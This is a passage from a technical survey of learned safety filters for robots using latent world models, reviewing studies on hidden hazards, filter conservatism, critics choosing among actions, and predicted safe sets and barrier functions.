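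Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state ẑ with the one inferred from the next camera image. The recent errors determine a radius q, and the filter uses the worst value nearby:

V̄ = the smallest V(z) over all z within distance q of ẑ.

On the slippery patch, the errors grow, V̄ falls, and the filter steers the car away from the obstacle in time. The method also has a guarantee, but it limits how often the prediction error exceeds q, not how often the car crashes. The method can react only after an error occurs, which may be enough for a car that starts to slip some distance from an obstacle, but not for a robot whose first wrong touch topples a tower.

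### Hazards missing from the image or the latent state

Some hazards do not appear in a camera image. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with colour and infrared cameras, but failed in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

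The team then trained a world model that takes only colour images as input but learns to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. Without an infrared camera, its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier and at more variable temperatures. Colour images contain little information about overheating, and the extra training can't add any. That training apparently helped the model learn that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but the filter still could not determine exactly when to lift it.

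In another test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The two bottles look the same in the image until rice spills. In over half of the cases where the next movements caused a spill, the colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 20%. Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to choose stricter thresholds, with a target of missing about 12% of spills.

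| Sensors | Full bottle: pours allowed | Empty bottle: pours allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch sensor | 14% | 60% |

The two systems are equally safe with a full bottle, but the colour-only one also blocks most harmless pours. Calibration can correct overconfidence without supplying the missing information.

A hazard can also be visible in the image but lost in the latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study a ball moving through a maze with one randomly placed block in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They divide the latent states and actions into cells of similar cases and measure the overlap, which is the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to catch every recorded hazard.

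The overlap was 96–97% for an ordinary world model, 94–96% for one also trained on safety labels, and 44–46% for a separate encoder trained only on those labels. Mootz and colleagues then trained a more flexible filter on each model's latent state and set all three filters to miss about 2% of hazards.

| Latent state | Safe actions refused | Block hazards missed | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
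| Ordinary world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The ordinary model's filter meets the 2% target overall but misses 15% of the hazards that the block causes, because its latent state does not record where the block is. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one, while the separate encoder did so in 86%. However, the separate encoder's filter allowed contact with the walls in 6% of runs, compared with 1% or less for the others. The study covers only one maze and one world model.

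### Detecting danger and choosing an action

A filter must both recognise danger and find a safe action. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tests these abilities separately on vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn images and a written instruction into robot movements. One policy, π0.5, completed 88% of runs on simulated household tasks, but only 70.5% of runs were free of violations such as pushing the wrong object or pressing too hard.

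These policies are partly random, so Bolla's filter can draw 16 candidate movements and execute one that it predicts to be safe. If all 16 seem unsafe, it also tries two simple lifting motions. When an exact copy of the simulator made the predictions, the share of safe runs rose from 70.5% to 94%, but task success fell to 83%.

Learned critics did much worse at choosing among movements. Bolla scored them by how often they rated an unsafe case as riskier than a safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across different situations, the best critics scored 0.864, and a critic that never received the proposed movement scored the same. When critics compared the 16 candidate movements in a single situation, they scored only 0.55 to 0.56. A high detection score may therefore show only that a critic recognises dangerous situations.

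Bolla did not test a latent reachability filter. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe candidates, so more suitable data might help. Choosing well among the candidates mattered less than having a good fallback. On two sets of tasks, a version that tried the lifting motions whenever the first candidate seemed unsafe came within 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points of the full filter's safety rate, but it still relied on the exact simulator to predict the outcome.

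*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* trains a world model of normal two-armed manipulation on images compressed by a pretrained NVIDIA network, and treats high uncertainty as a sign of failure. Engineers do not have to describe each kind of failure in advance, but the detector only recognizes failures and does not provide a recovery action.

### Predicting a safe set from one observation

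If the equations of motion are known and only the map is missing, a network can learn to predict the safe set directly. Toufighi, Bui and colleagues (2024) do this for a wheeled indoor robot in *Decision Boundary Learning For Safe Vision-based Navigation*. They compute best-controller tubes on known building maps, render images from random positions, and sample waypoints that the robot could reach within 6 seconds. They label a waypoint unsafe if the path to it enters the tube, even if the waypoint itself is safe.

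The network takes one colour image and the current speed, and outputs the coefficients of a polynomial that separates safe waypoints from unsafe ones. In simulation it classified 85.7% of waypoints correctly and caught 91.2% of the unsafe ones. An ordinary classifier caught 93.8% of the unsafe ones but does not give an explicit boundary that a human operator can see on the camera image. Toufighi and colleagues also ran the network on a real robot in unfamiliar rooms, but they report no accuracy figures for those tests.

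Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, predict a control barrier function, which limits how quickly a robot may approach the edge of its safe set. The filter can then adjust a command slightly and early, instead of replacing it at the last moment. The input is a map of occupied and free space around the robot, not a camera image. The network predicts a correction r that can't be negative, and the barrier function is

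h(x) = d(x) − r(x),

where d is the distance to the nearest observed obstacle. Inside an obstacle d is negative, so h is negative too, and the predicted safe set can never overlap an observed obstacle, however poor the network's prediction is. The set may still include states from which a collision is unavoidable, if r is too small there, and it ignores obstacles that are out of view.

In hardware tests, a ground robot with this filter succeeded in all 10 runs, compared with 7 of 10 for the best alternative planner. A version without the built-in guarantee also succeeded in all 10, so the test doesn't show how much the guarantee adds. The method assumes obstacles stand still, and its training data come from grid solvers, which limits it to about six state variables. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) applies the same gradual correction to latent states, where the filter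 can learn from recorded images and actions without equations of motion.
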